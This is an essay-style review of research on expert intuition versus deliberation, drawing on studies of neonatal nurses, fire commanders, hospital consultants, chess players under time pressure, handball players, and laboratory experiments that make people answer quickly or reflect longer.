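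The best-known example is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's (1993) study of 22 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. As Kahneman and Klein describe the study, the nurses couldn't at first say how they knew. The researchers then took them through specific incidents and identified cues and patterns, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague, Gamblian, later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a training programme that spread widely.

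This is good evidence that the nurses had knowledge they could not put into words and that others could learn it. It is weaker evidence that their hunches were accurate. A nurse who suspected infection in every infant would also suspect every real infection before the blood test showed it, so the hunches need checking against the infants who turned out to be well.

For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) asked nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the newborns who develop it. Each nurse was asked to describe a case in which she had rightly suspected the disease, then one in which her hunch had been wrong and one in which she had missed the early signs. This method can't show how often each kind of case occurs, but it gets nurses to talk about their errors.

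Each early sign of the disease is almost useless on its own, because nearly every infant in intensive care shows some of them at some point. Textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late ones. The nurses relied on combinations of signs, which Militello turned into a framework. A nurse who sees one or two early abdominal signs, such as a swelling belly, becomes mildly suspicious and looks for more. If she finds two or more together with signs of infection, she usually calls a doctor, who may stop the infant's feeds. Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, needs attention at once.

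A trainee who works through this framework as a checklist would be deliberating, using cues that came from other nurses' intuitions. One item, "look of the baby", would not help her much, which suggests that some of the nurses' knowledge remained unspoken.

Militello expected highly experienced nurses to assess infants differently from newer ones, but found few differences. She suggested that two years might be long enough to learn the skill. But the less experienced group had only five nurses, against 14 in the other, and she compared the strategies the nurses described. Two nurses may describe the same strategy but differ in how well they can see that an infant's colour has changed.

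### Doctors taking referrals by telephone

Researchers have since reported the same pattern in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. *Expert decision-making in clinicians* (Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo, 2025) applied Klein's categories to senior doctors (consultants) in a British hospital. When a family doctor or paramedic telephones about a patient, these consultants decide whether the patient needs a hospital bed, urgent outpatient care or something else. Irvine, herself a consultant, recorded her own thoughts during or just after six such decisions, and observed 41 by five colleagues and 20 by three trainees. She interviewed each doctor for three to five minutes as soon as the call ended, which left far less time for forgetting than the fireground interviews did.

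The consultants and trainees both relied mainly on familiar patterns, but only the consultants devised new solutions. The consultants said solutions came to them one at a time. They checked each for problems, accepted it if it was good enough, and otherwise waited for another. Unless a patient clearly needed admission, the trainees mostly described thinking of several solutions and choosing between them.

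In one of Irvine's own calls, a paramedic described a 42-year-old woman with chest pain. Irvine thought of an outpatient appointment almost immediately, but she kept the idea to herself and consciously looked for evidence against it. She thought of three dangerous diagnoses. A letter from a recent hospital visit ruled out two, and a chest X-ray reassured her about the third, a tear in the main artery from the heart, so she stuck with her first idea.

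She had also felt relief on hearing the woman's age. When she analysed the call later, she realised she was relieved because she feared overcrowding in the department, and a younger patient was less likely to need a bed. She learned to distinguish that relief from the ease she felt when a decision seemed right for the patient. But this distinction is based on her own introspection, and overcrowding sometimes did change what the consultants decided.

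Irvine was both the only observer and one of the people observed, and she studied a single department during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two of the four consultants who later discussed whether the findings matched their experience had taken part in the study. More important for comparing intuition with deliberation, the study reports no patient outcomes. Irvine and colleagues therefore have no evidence that the consultants' patients did better than the trainees', though they call intuition "an optimal strategy for human decision-making in this context". The study does show that the consultants worked much as the fire commanders described their own work.

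### When experts recognise the wrong thing

The fireground study includes several misjudgements. In one, a captain answered a call about a basement fire in a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke from the front, went down to the basement and found the laundry chute in flames. Firefighters attack a fire in a vertical shaft from above, and he assumed he had arrived early in the fire, so he decided to send a hose to the second floor. His crew took it to the first instead and found that the fire had already passed them. He sent another hose to the second floor and a third to the third floor, but each time the fire was already higher. He switched from putting out the fire to getting people out only when he saw flames along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing. His crews and the reinforcements evacuated about 20 people.

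The rule the commander used was sound, but he was wrong about how far the fire had climbed. He did not consider evacuation while he believed he could contain the fire. Comparing options might have led him to consider it, but might also have lost him time.

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with some of the US Navy's most advanced technology, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy responded with a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, and the following year 30 researchers met to compare what they had learned from firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others. Kahneman and Klein date the naturalistic decision-making movement from that meeting. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) then set out the approach in *Decision Making in Action*. The field has a reputation for admiring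 experts, but it developed partly in response to an expert error. That error is hard to blame on intuition in particular, because the crew had a great deal of equipment for gathering and analysing information.

The other case is Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, killing three passengers. Vidulich and Tsang cite an analysis by Clewley and Nixon, who note that the pilots had 26,000 flight hours between them. They still failed to recognise that the aircraft was outside the safety limits for its approach, and so did not respond as required. Clewley and Nixon suggest that training built around typical events may leave pilots poorly prepared to recognise unusual ones.

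The captain in the house fire had not recognised his situation either, but he noticed that it did not match his expectations. In the recognition-primed model, such a mismatch should make the expert stop and reassess. The model is little help in predicting who will notice one, and the fireground study has few cases to draw on, since a mismatch prompted a change of plan at only three of the 156 decision points.

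### How much the interviews can prove

All the fireground evidence depends on memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents were more than three years old, and the captain described the house fire ten years after it happened. He could name the heat and the quiet as warning signs, but that does not prove they made him act at the time. By the time he described the fire, he knew that the floor had collapsed and why, and knowing the outcome makes some details seem more important.

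Retelling can also simplify a story. In the main text of the 1988 report, the captain orders his crew out and the floor collapses within a minute. The fuller account in the appendix adds that the crew said a man was missing as they left, and the captain stayed behind to look for him. The captain had sent that man outside to rest a short time earlier. When the floor of the next room collapsed, the captain had to jump out of a window. If the appendix is right, he sensed the danger correctly but lost track of one of his men in the same few minutes.

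To address the problem of memory, Klein and colleagues asked officers to recreate what they had been seeing and hearing rather than simply asking why they had acted. They also pressed first for signs of calculation and comparison, and turned to other explanations only when they found none, so officers who wanted to please the interviewer should have reported more deliberation than there really was. This makes the low count of comparisons more believable. Commanders may still have briefly considered options and forgotten them, and the researchers didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. They described their data as a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model.

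Another difficulty is that these studies did not choose their experts by how often they were right. The fire officers had rank and long service, nurse managers nominated Militello's senior nurses, and Irvine and colleagues assumed that consultants were experts because their profession treats them as such. Colleagues may be good judges of a fire captain, whose mistakes they can see, but poor judges of someone whose errors come to light years later or never. Long experience produces reliable intuition only under certain conditions, which not every job meets.

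Klein and colleagues selected the 32 incidents for difficulty, and they chose five partly because the outcome had been disappointing, so the sample was not limited to successes. But the officers chose many of the stories, and people are more likely to recount a narrow escape than a hunch that came to nothing. The captain's evacuation is memorable because the floor fell in. If it had held, he might have forgotten the episode, or remembered pulling his crew out of a house they could have saved.

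Nobody made a comparable group of commanders deliberate, and Klein and colleagues, who were studying how commanders decided, did not score whether the decisions were correct. The closest thing to a comparison is the fire at the pumping station. The local chiefs had never seen such a fire and compared options in eight of their 22 decisions. They deliberated intensely, took a day off to plan, and repeatedly failed to put out a burning oil tank. Then two specialists arrived, looked the site over and immediately knew what to do. This is weak evidence that recognition works better than deliberation, because the chiefs deliberated only because they lacked the experience to do anything else. An earlier group of supposed experts had also failed, despite being as confident as the specialists.

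In two experiments mentioned in the report, by Zakay and Wooler and by Rouse, training in analytical methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but there was no sign that it helped when time was short. This fits the researchers' view that comparing options is of little use in an emergency, but it also suggests that commanders might do better by comparing options when a fire gives them a few minutes to spare. The researchers rated 61 of the 156 decisions as made when neither a life nor control of the fire was under immediate threat.

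Field researchers reply that laboratory comparisons leave out what they most want to understand. Like Gigerenzer, they object to experiments on students doing unfamiliar tasks, and they add that these participants have nothing at stake after the session ends. The experimenter also usually supplies the options, whereas the fire commanders never chose from a ready-made list in 156 decisions. A commander can also learn by acting. At a fire in a plastics factory, one chief aimed his hoses at what he took to be the source and waited for the smoke to turn white, which should have happened within a minute. When it didn't, he knew the fire was somewhere else. Participants in an experiment that allows only a single answer get no credit for choosing an action that will quickly reveal a mistake.

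This is a strong reason not to apply results from students to fire captains, but it doesn't show that the captains' first ideas were better than their second ones would have been. To find that out, researchers need to study experts who still have their skill and something at stake, and whose choices can be scored. Many researchers have therefore turned to chess and sport.

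## Fast and slow decisions in chess and sport

A fire cannot be fought twice, so nobody can say what would have happened if a commander had done something else. In chess, a computer can compare every move in a game with the alternatives. Vidulich and Tsang list two further advantages for researchers: strict time limits and an objective measure of skill. That measure is the Elo rating, which players earn from their results. Beginners are below 1,000 and grandmasters usually above 2,500. The gap d between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

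expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player who is 100 points ahead should therefore score about 64%, and one who is 400 points ahead about 91%.

In a standard chess tournament, players have about three minutes per move. In blitz they have five minutes for the whole game, or roughly 7.5 seconds per move. Chess programs, known as engines, score each position in pawns, so a move that loses the equivalent of one pawn counts as an error of size 1.

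Chess involves less uncertainty than firefighting, since both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. It is hard because each position leads to far more continuations than anyone can examine. Results from chess are therefore better evidence about overload and lack of time than about an unpredictable future.

### Seeing patterns on the board

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. Top players looked about as far ahead as amateurs and considered about as many continuations. Even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 before they moved. Yet a world champion understood a position better after five seconds than a candidate master did after 15 minutes, according to Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*

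In the theory Chase and Simon proposed in 1973, which *Expert Chess Memory* revisits, chess masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. Each chunk is linked in memory to possible moves, so a master can usually find a good one with only a moderate amount of looking ahead. Masters can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, but they lose most of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random, so good general memory can't explain their recall.

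Remembering a position is different from choosing a move, however, and later research weakened de Groot's finding about search. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet found that stronger players did search more and deeper, and some of the figures they recorded were ten times those in earlier studies. They concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and calculate extensively when the position is complex and they have time.

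### How much skill survives in fast games

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players had less than 5% of the normal time. Their blitz results still accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variation in their ratings. Blitz narrowed the gaps between players somewhat, but less so among stronger ones. Because players had so little time to calculate, Burns concluded that differences in skill come largely from fast processes such as recognition.

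Vidulich and Tsang object that this leaves 19% to 36% of the variation unexplained. A more serious problem is that a correlation compares players only with one another. If everyone's moves became twice as bad in blitz, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Players also still deliberate in blitz. Chang and Lane found that blitz players, especially strong ones, spend considerable time on some moves. Someone who calculates well in three minutes may also calculate well in 20 seconds, which would also raise the correlation.

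Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, two of whom had worked on the fireground study, compared the quality of moves by three masters and three weaker club players, in blitz and in games that allowed 90 minutes for 40 moves. Only the weaker players' moves got worse in blitz. But the study had just six players, and a chess expert rated the moves by judgement. In the slower games, those ratings did not distinguish the masters from the club players, whom the masters should have beaten almost every time. The ratings could therefore easily have missed a decline in the masters' play in blitz.

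While he was world champion, Garry Kasparov sometimes played teams of about half a dozen strong opponents at once, with much less time per move than in a tournament. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) calculated that he played these matches at the level of someone rated 2,646, compared with his usual 2,750. They called this only slightly lower and took it as evidence that recognition matters more than looking ahead.

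A drop of 104 points is considerable at that level. By the formula above, Kasparov at his tournament strength would have scored about 65% against a player at his strength in the simultaneous games. Van Harreveld and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, point out that the drop would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth at the time, or to about 60th in the rankings when they wrote. He still played remarkably well for someone dividing his attention among half a dozen opponents. The result supports the claim that fast processes can produce excellent chess, but not the claim that further thought adds little.

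### What extra time adds

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess engine to compare grandmasters' standard games with rapid ones, which allowed about a minute per move. The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in the rapid games.

Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared each player's first idea with the same player's later choice. They gave players five minutes per position to find the best move while thinking aloud, and a program scored both the first move they mentioned and the one they finally chose. The stronger group had an average rating of 2,194 and the weaker group 1,836. Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, most of all in difficult positions. Vidulich and Tsang report how often players ended up with the first move they had mentioned:

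| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players were thus much more likely to keep their first idea when a good move was easy to find, but in difficult positions they abandoned it about as often as the weaker players did. One weakness of the method is that people thinking aloud may mention a move just to start examining it, without feeling that it is right. Judging their intuition by the first move they mention might therefore underrate it.

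The largest gap in this evidence was at the very top, and in April 2026 Vidulich and Tsang published two studies that help to fill it. The first used the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands, which in 1998 and 1999 held a blitz event alongside the standard one. Twenty grandmasters played in both, including eight of the world's top ten. Vidulich and Tsang matched 104 pairs of games so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds. They counted any move that the engine could improve on as a blunder, however small, and averaged the loss over all the moves the engine had scored:

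| | Standard | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Proportion of moves that were blunders | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average size of a blunder, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The expected blunder per move was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 players. In standard games, it averaged 0.39 for losers and 0.15 for winners.

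This is strong evidence that time to think improves even the best players' moves, but it also shows that they can play well with much less of it. The grandmasters had one twenty-fourth of the time in blitz, yet the engine could not improve on 73% of their moves, compared with 80% in standard games. Their mistakes in blitz were 50% larger, though, and one large mistake can lose a game. Recognition may supply most of a grandmaster's moves, while calculation prevents some of the serious errors.

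Vidulich and Tsang go further and conclude that their results are inconsistent with intuition being the primary basis of expertise. That doesn't quite follow, because a grandmaster could owe most of her advantage over an amateur to recognition and still play better when she has time to check her ideas. Burns asked what makes one player better than another, while Vidulich and Tsang asked whether the same player does better with more time. The second question is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a first impression or keep thinking, and in chess it is usually better to keep thinking if the clock allows.

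### Why slow moves look worse than fast ones

In standard games, players decide how long to spend on each move. Vidulich and Tsang's second study covered 11 world championship matches between seven players, all champions at some point. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The match reports gave times mostly in whole minutes, so the researchers classed a move as fast if the recorded time had not changed.

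The players averaged more than six minutes on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40, as the deadline approached. Their expected blunder rose steadily from move 21 to move 40. It then fell sharply over the next five moves, when the players had more time and slowed down.

Yet from move 21 on, fast moves generally had a lower expected blunder than slow ones, except in moves 36 to 40, where the fast moves became much worse. Fast moves from move 21 on were also worse when players had five minutes or less on the clock than when they had more time left. The champions evidently knew fairly well which moves they could make quickly when they were free to choose, but time pressure forced them to play quickly in positions that needed thought.

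An invented example shows how a player's slow moves can be worse than her fast ones even though thinking helps her. She faces 100 easy positions and 100 hard ones. In the easy ones she finds the best move 95% of the time, whether she thinks for ten seconds or five minutes. In the hard ones she finds it 40% of the time after ten seconds and 60% after five minutes. She therefore moves quickly in the easy positions and takes five minutes over the hard ones, so her fast moves are right 95% of the time and her slow moves only 60%. Someone who saw only those two figures might advise her to stop thinking, but she would then find the best move in 20 fewer positions.

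The same problem affects fast moves made under pressure, because players often run short of time in games that were already difficult. The improvement after move 40 helps address this because it occurs in the same games. It is also uncertain which moves were really fast, since players can think during the opponent's turn and an instant reply may follow several minutes of calculation.

Researchers have tried to remove the effect of difficulty by measuring it. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional games, comparing moves by the same player within the same game. In standard games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move. The figure fell only to 1.8 points after they controlled for the time left on the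 clock, the number of positions an engine had to examine, and the gap between the best move and the next best. They found the same pattern in rapid and blitz games, in winning and losing positions, and in stronger and weaker players.

Sunde and colleagues do not read this as evidence against deliberation, because they think their measures miss some of the difficulty that players experience. A position that is simple for a computer can baffle a person. There is some support for this from an engine trained to imitate human players, which picks a move without looking ahead. The professionals chose better moves in positions where the engine's move was closer to the best one.

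Slower decisions can be less accurate partly because of when people stop thinking. A player who quickly sees that one move is clearly better will play it, and will usually be right. If nothing stands out, she keeps looking and may never find the answer. Long thought is then a sign of a hard position, much as a long hospital stay is a sign of serious illness. Extra time may still improve her chances in that position, but we can't tell from the association between long thought and worse moves.

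Thinking hard about every difficult position would be wasteful, because in some of them it doesn't help. According to Sunde and colleagues, Russek and colleagues measured the benefit of looking ahead as the difference in value between a chess engine's best move and the move it ranked highest before searching. They found that online players spent longer on positions where this difference was large. Related research found that time pressure does the most damage in the same kind of position. Chang and Lane, and Sigman and colleagues, found that stronger players vary their time more from move to move, so part of their skill may lie in deciding when to stop and think.

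### Take-the-first

The best-known evidence for trusting a first idea comes from handball. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed that experienced players think of good options before bad ones, so they can do well by choosing the first that comes to mind. They argued that experience strengthens the links between a type of situation and the actions that have worked in it, so those actions come to mind first. The idea resembles the recognition-primed decision model, except that players don't imagine how an option would play out before choosing it.

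Johnson and Raab tested this in the experiment that Gigerenzer cites, in which players responded to a frozen video clip. *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win* (Bennis and Pachur, 2011) describes the procedure. The players, teenagers from local clubs, saw ten seconds of an attack before giving their first choice. They then had 45 seconds to name other options before choosing the best of everything they had named. Four coaches of professional-level teams later rated the options.

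The coaches judged first options appropriate more often than later ones, by no more than about ten percentage points. The players kept their first option about 60% of the time. Had they always kept it, they would have chosen better than they did after 45 seconds of extra thought, so their intuition beat their own deliberation. However, the choices were measured by the coaches' opinions, and no one had to carry out the action against real defenders. The freeze also gave the players more time to think than they would ever have in a match.

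Later studies found similar patterns. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, cite support from basketball, among other sports. In one basketball experiment, 72 students chose their first option on 70% of trials, and their earlier options were again better than their later ones. Raab and Laborde (2011), in *When to blink and when to think*, tested 54 handball players and found that those who preferred intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. But the expert players were also more intuitive, so skill may explain both the preference and the good choices. In contrast, Hinz (2023) found no difference in decision time between elite and amateur handball players in one test, and in another the elite players took extra time.

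Chess allows a better test, since an engine can check the ratings. Medvegy and colleagues gave 34 players four positions. The players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list others they would consider, and four minutes to calculate and choose a final move. Two grandmasters, helped by an engine, scored the moves from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 3.05 for the quick moves to 3.36 for the final ones. But the ten masters, whose average rating was 2,506, did equally well at both speeds, and their first move was better than their second or third. In the two weaker groups, extra time helped, and the moves players listed earlier were no better than those they listed later.

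This suggests that a first idea becomes trustworthy only at a very high level of skill. But ten masters and four positions are too few to show that extra time doesn't help masters, and the groups did not differ statistically significantly in how much they gained from it. The Wijk aan Zee grandmasters, who were even stronger with an average rating of 2,671, clearly played better with more time.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment online with the same four positions and 92 players, most of them well below master level. The players kept their first move only about 37% of the time, and that move was not significantly better than later ones. According to the abstract, intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but the paper's averages are hard to reconcile with this. Expert ratings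 rose from an average of 2.32 under time pressure to 2.93 without it, and the engine's scores also improved.

Stronger players did not think of fewer moves. The masters in the 2022 experiment listed 3.6 moves on average and the weakest group listed 2.8, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger 2026 sample, higher-rated players tended to list more moves, especially in the two positions that required precise calculation.

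### When more options make a choice worse

Johnson and Raab observed that the average quality of a handball player's options fell as the player listed more of them. Adding a poor option lowers the average but doesn't make the best option any worse, so a longer list does harm only when the player picks one of the worse options.

Suppose a player's first idea is good in 70 situations out of 100, and her second is good half the time, regardless of the first. If she switches to the second idea in 40 random situations, she can expect 62 good choices, eight fewer than if she never switched. But if she can spot the 30 bad first ideas and switches only then, she can expect 85. Generating more options therefore helps people who can tell good ones from bad ones, and hurts those who can't but switch anyway.

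Chess players can test a move by imagining it, finding the opponent's best reply and checking whether the move still works. A handball player looking at a frozen picture can't find out which way a defender was about to run, so 45 more seconds may produce more reasons for a choice but not better ones. This may be why deliberation improved choices in most of the chess experiments but not in handball. Consistent with this, Medvegy and colleagues found that extra time improved moves in tactical positions, where a player can calculate a concrete sequence, but made no significant difference in strategic ones, where the benefits of a move appear much later.

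Raab and Gigerenzer expect take-the-first to work when options differ widely in quality and the person has learned from feedback which ones succeed. Without such learning, there is no particular reason to expect the first idea to be the best. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, contrast the handball result with research on creativity, in which people who produce more ideas also tend to produce better ones. Someone naming a new product, for example, has little reason to stop at the first idea.

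### Thinking about a practised movement

Athletes often say that thinking ruins their performance, and some experiments support this. In 2002 Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while either paying attention to their swing and saying "stop" when it ended, or listening for a particular tone in a recording. The golfers putted more accurately while listening for the tone. Experienced footballers also dribbled more slowly with their better foot when they had to keep track of which side of it had touched the ball. Novices did better when they paid attention to what their foot was doing.

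The usual explanation is that practice joins the parts of a movement into one sequence that runs without step-by-step control, and that attending to a single part breaks up the sequence. Beilock and Carr had earlier found that skilled golfers remembered less about individual putts than novices did, as one would expect if skilled golfers were not monitoring each step. Not everyone accepts that expert movement is so automatic. *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action* (2023) surveys the debate and argues that experts can perform automatic actions intelligently.

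These experiments are little help in deciding whether to trust a first idea, because the golfers didn't have to choose what to do. They only had to get the ball to the hole. Raab and Gigerenzer separate the decision about what to do, such as shooting at goal, from the decision about how to do it, such as curving the ball around a defender. Attention to the body can spoil the shot without affecting the quality of the choice. The distinction is obvious in chess, where thinking about how to pick up a piece doesn't lose anyone the game. A footballer can work out the evening before a match which corner the goalkeeper is least likely to cover, and still take a better penalty if she doesn't think about her ankle.

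## Experiments that make people answer quickly or think longer

Chess players choose how long to think and tend to take longer in hard positions, so comparing their fast and slow moves doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning people to answer quickly or think longer. If both groups get the same problems and are large enough to be similar in ability, a difference in accuracy should come from the treatment. But the comparison tests intuition against deliberation only if the quick group relies more on intuition and the slow group deliberates more, which researchers have often assumed without checking.

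### Ways of making people hurry or reflect

The simplest method is to tell people either to go with their first impression or to think carefully. Researchers can also limit deliberation by setting a deadline or adding a second task, such as memorising a pattern of dots while answering, which takes up the working memory that deliberation needs. They get people to deliberate more by making them wait before answering, paying them for correct answers or asking them to give reasons.

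Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, compared these methods on 3,667 adults in Britain. Everyone answered five questions with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem, and then rated how far they had relied on reason rather than gut reactions. The table shows the main groups' results. "Same" means the group's rating did not differ significantly from the controls'.

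| What the researchers did | Average score out of 5 | Self-rated use of reason, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Told people to rely on emotion | 1.4 | lower |
| Set a 5-second limit | 1.5 | lower |
| Set a 10-second limit | 1.6 | lower |
| Made people memorise dots | 1.9 | same |
| Nothing (controls) | 2.2 | – |
| Told people to rely on reason | 2.3 | higher |
| Made people wait 20 seconds | 2.3 | same |
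| Paid for correct answers | 2.5 | same |
| Asked for written reasons | 2.5 | higher |
| Gave training about three common biases | 3.2 | higher |

People told to rely on reason reported reasoning much more than the controls did, but they scored no better. An experimenter who checked the instruction only by asking participants would wrongly conclude that it had worked. Making people wait didn't raise scores either. For a 10-second wait this is hardly surprising, because the controls already took about 19 seconds per question. Another popular method, having people write about a time when careful reasoning or intuition had turned out well, also didn't change scores, and about a third of the people who started the writing task gave up.

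Making people think less is easier, but deadlines can make intuition look worse than it is. Participants with a five-second limit met it only 30% of the time. Time pressure also increased the number of answers that were neither correct nor tempting, such as a ball that costs 9 pence. Someone who picks an answer at random because she hasn't finished reading isn't using intuition. The memory task and the instruction to rely on emotion lowered scores without significantly increasing these odd mistakes.

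Instructions that slow people down may not change their answers. In *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy*, people judged whether everyday arguments were sound while researchers tracked their mouse movements. Those told to think analytically took longer but did not change their minds more often.

### What slowing down adds

Many experiments compare a fast group with a slow one and leave out people who work at their own pace. If the slow group does better, it may be because thinking longer helps, or only because hurrying hurts. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) included all three groups in an experiment with 1,706 Americans. Each participant faced 12 statistical problems. One describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist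 movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

| | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to give the first answer that came to mind | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Own pace | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Instructions to reflect deeply | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

Hurrying reduced performance by nearly seven percentage points, while extra reflection improved it by less than three, a gain that was statistically significant in only some of the analyses. People who were neither hurried nor made to reflect seem to have already done most of the thinking that would help them. Advice to slow down may still help someone who is rushing.

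The gain may be small because thinking longer doesn't help people who don't know the relevant rule. They may just consider more carefully how well Linda fits their idea of a feminist. At least a day before the main test, Lawson and colleagues gave everyone easier versions of the problems, without a tempting wrong answer. For example, they asked whether Sally's car was more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. People who got these right did better on the matching hard problems, even after the researchers accounted for numeracy and general knowledge of the other rules. But people who knew the rule didn't gain more from the instruction to reflect, as they should have if missing knowledge were the whole explanation.

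Large rewards don't help much either. In a Nairobi experiment described by Lawson and colleagues, Enke and colleagues offered participants about a month's salary for correct answers. The participants took substantially longer, but their accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, accuracy rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people know the arithmetic needed for at least one of its questions, so extra effort can lead them to the answer.

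### Two answers to one problem

Researchers can also collect a fast and a slow answer from the same person. This is the two-response design, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues used in 2011. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, used a strict version with problems like this one:

1. The participant reads that a study contains businessmen and firemen.
2. A grid with four crosses appears for two seconds, and she tries to memorise it.
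3. She reads that Person K, drawn at random from the study, is brave.
4. She learns that there are 996 businessmen and four firemen, and has three seconds to say which K is more likely to be.
5. She rates her confidence and picks out the grid she saw from four alternatives.
6. The problem appears again, and she gives a final answer with no time limit and nothing to memorise.

The researchers discarded trials in which the participant missed the deadline or chose the wrong grid, about 16% of all trials. The memory task matters because a quick thinker might otherwise deliberate a little in three seconds.

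Many people answer "fireman", because firemen are supposed to be brave. But even if a fireman were ten times as likely as a businessman to be described that way, the odds would still be about 25 to 1 in favour of a businessman.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, review two-response studies of several kinds of reasoning problem and report that people who end up with the right answer often had it from the start, so deliberation did not have to correct their intuition. But deliberation does correct some wrong first answers. In the group that Boissin and colleagues did not train, about 40% of first answers and 60% of final ones were correct at the start of the experiment, so at least a third of the correct final answers must have been corrections.

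Some people who give a wrong first answer seem to sense that something is wrong. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. In three experiments, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys found that people who answered such questions wrongly were less confident than when they correctly answered ordinary ones. This was true even of first answers given under time pressure, so they didn't need to think for long to feel some doubt.

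Boissin and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to give better first answers. Between two sets of problems, 50 participants worked through three examples and read a short explanation of each. The other 51 saw the same examples without explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems in which the stereotype pointed to the wrong group.

| | First answer, before | First answer, after | Final answer, before | Final answer, after |
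|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 27% | 75% | 54% | 86% |
| Without explanations | 40% | 46% | 60% | 70% |

The training improved first answers even more than final ones. Most trained participants no longer had to correct their first answers, and the benefit lasted at least two months in follow-up tests. Something similar happens on a larger scale to chess players, who come to see at a glance what they once had to work out.

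But training did not help with other kinds of problem, such as working out what place you are in after overtaking the car in fifth. The larger group was also always the correct answer in the trained problems, so some participants may have learned to choose it every time instead of developing a better feeling for probability.

### When more thinking leads the same way

Some people keep giving the stereotyped answer however long they think. To explain this, Beucler and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Vain*, use an evidence-accumulation model. In models of this kind, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough, and then gives that answer. The average speed and direction in which the evidence builds up is called the drift:

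drift = (weight on stereotype × strength of stereotype) + (weight on group sizes × strength of group sizes)

Suppose positive numbers count towards "businessman" and negative numbers towards "fireman". In one problem, the group sizes have a strength of +2 and the stereotype has a strength of −1. A person who gives both a weight of 1 has a drift of +1 and will usually answer "businessman". Someone who gives the group sizes a weight of 1 but the stereotype a weight of 3 has a drift of −1 and will usually answer "fireman".

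In this model, a more careful person waits for more evidence before answering, so random noise is less likely to determine the answer. On this problem, waiting makes the first person more accurate but the second less accurate, because the extra evidence mostly takes her towards the wrong answer. She also uses her time badly, since a strong stereotype gives her a fast drift and a quick, confident mistake, while she hesitates over problems in which the two kinds of evidence nearly cancel out for her.

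The experiment behind the model had 151 participants. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025) described it earlier in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*. Each person answered 240 problems, with many different group sizes and stereotypes of different strengths. The researchers used language models to estimate how strongly a word such as "muscular" suggests a bodybuilder rather than an accountant. About 54% of participants relied mainly on stereotypes, 17% mainly on group sizes, and 28% used both. For most people, one weighted sum accounted for their choices, confidence and speed.

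The researchers then pooled earlier data from 2,428 people to see whether those who thought longer were more likely to correct a wrong first answer. Beucler and De Neys report that thinking longer made little difference for the most biased reasoners and helped less biased people more. They describe the decision to deliberate as something of a gamble.

These pooled data have the same weakness as the chess data, because participants chose how long to spend on their final answers. Lawson and colleagues assigned people to reflect and found a small effect, which is better evidence that extra time often adds little. But the model also suggests that thought could help a biased person when it changes the weights. Three short explanations seem to have done this for many of the people Boissin and colleagues trained.

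### From puzzles to uncertain decisions

Researchers choose these puzzles because many people's first answer is wrong, so the results can't show how often first answers are wrong in everyday life. Lawson and colleagues warn against applying their results to preferences or to problems without a statistical rule.

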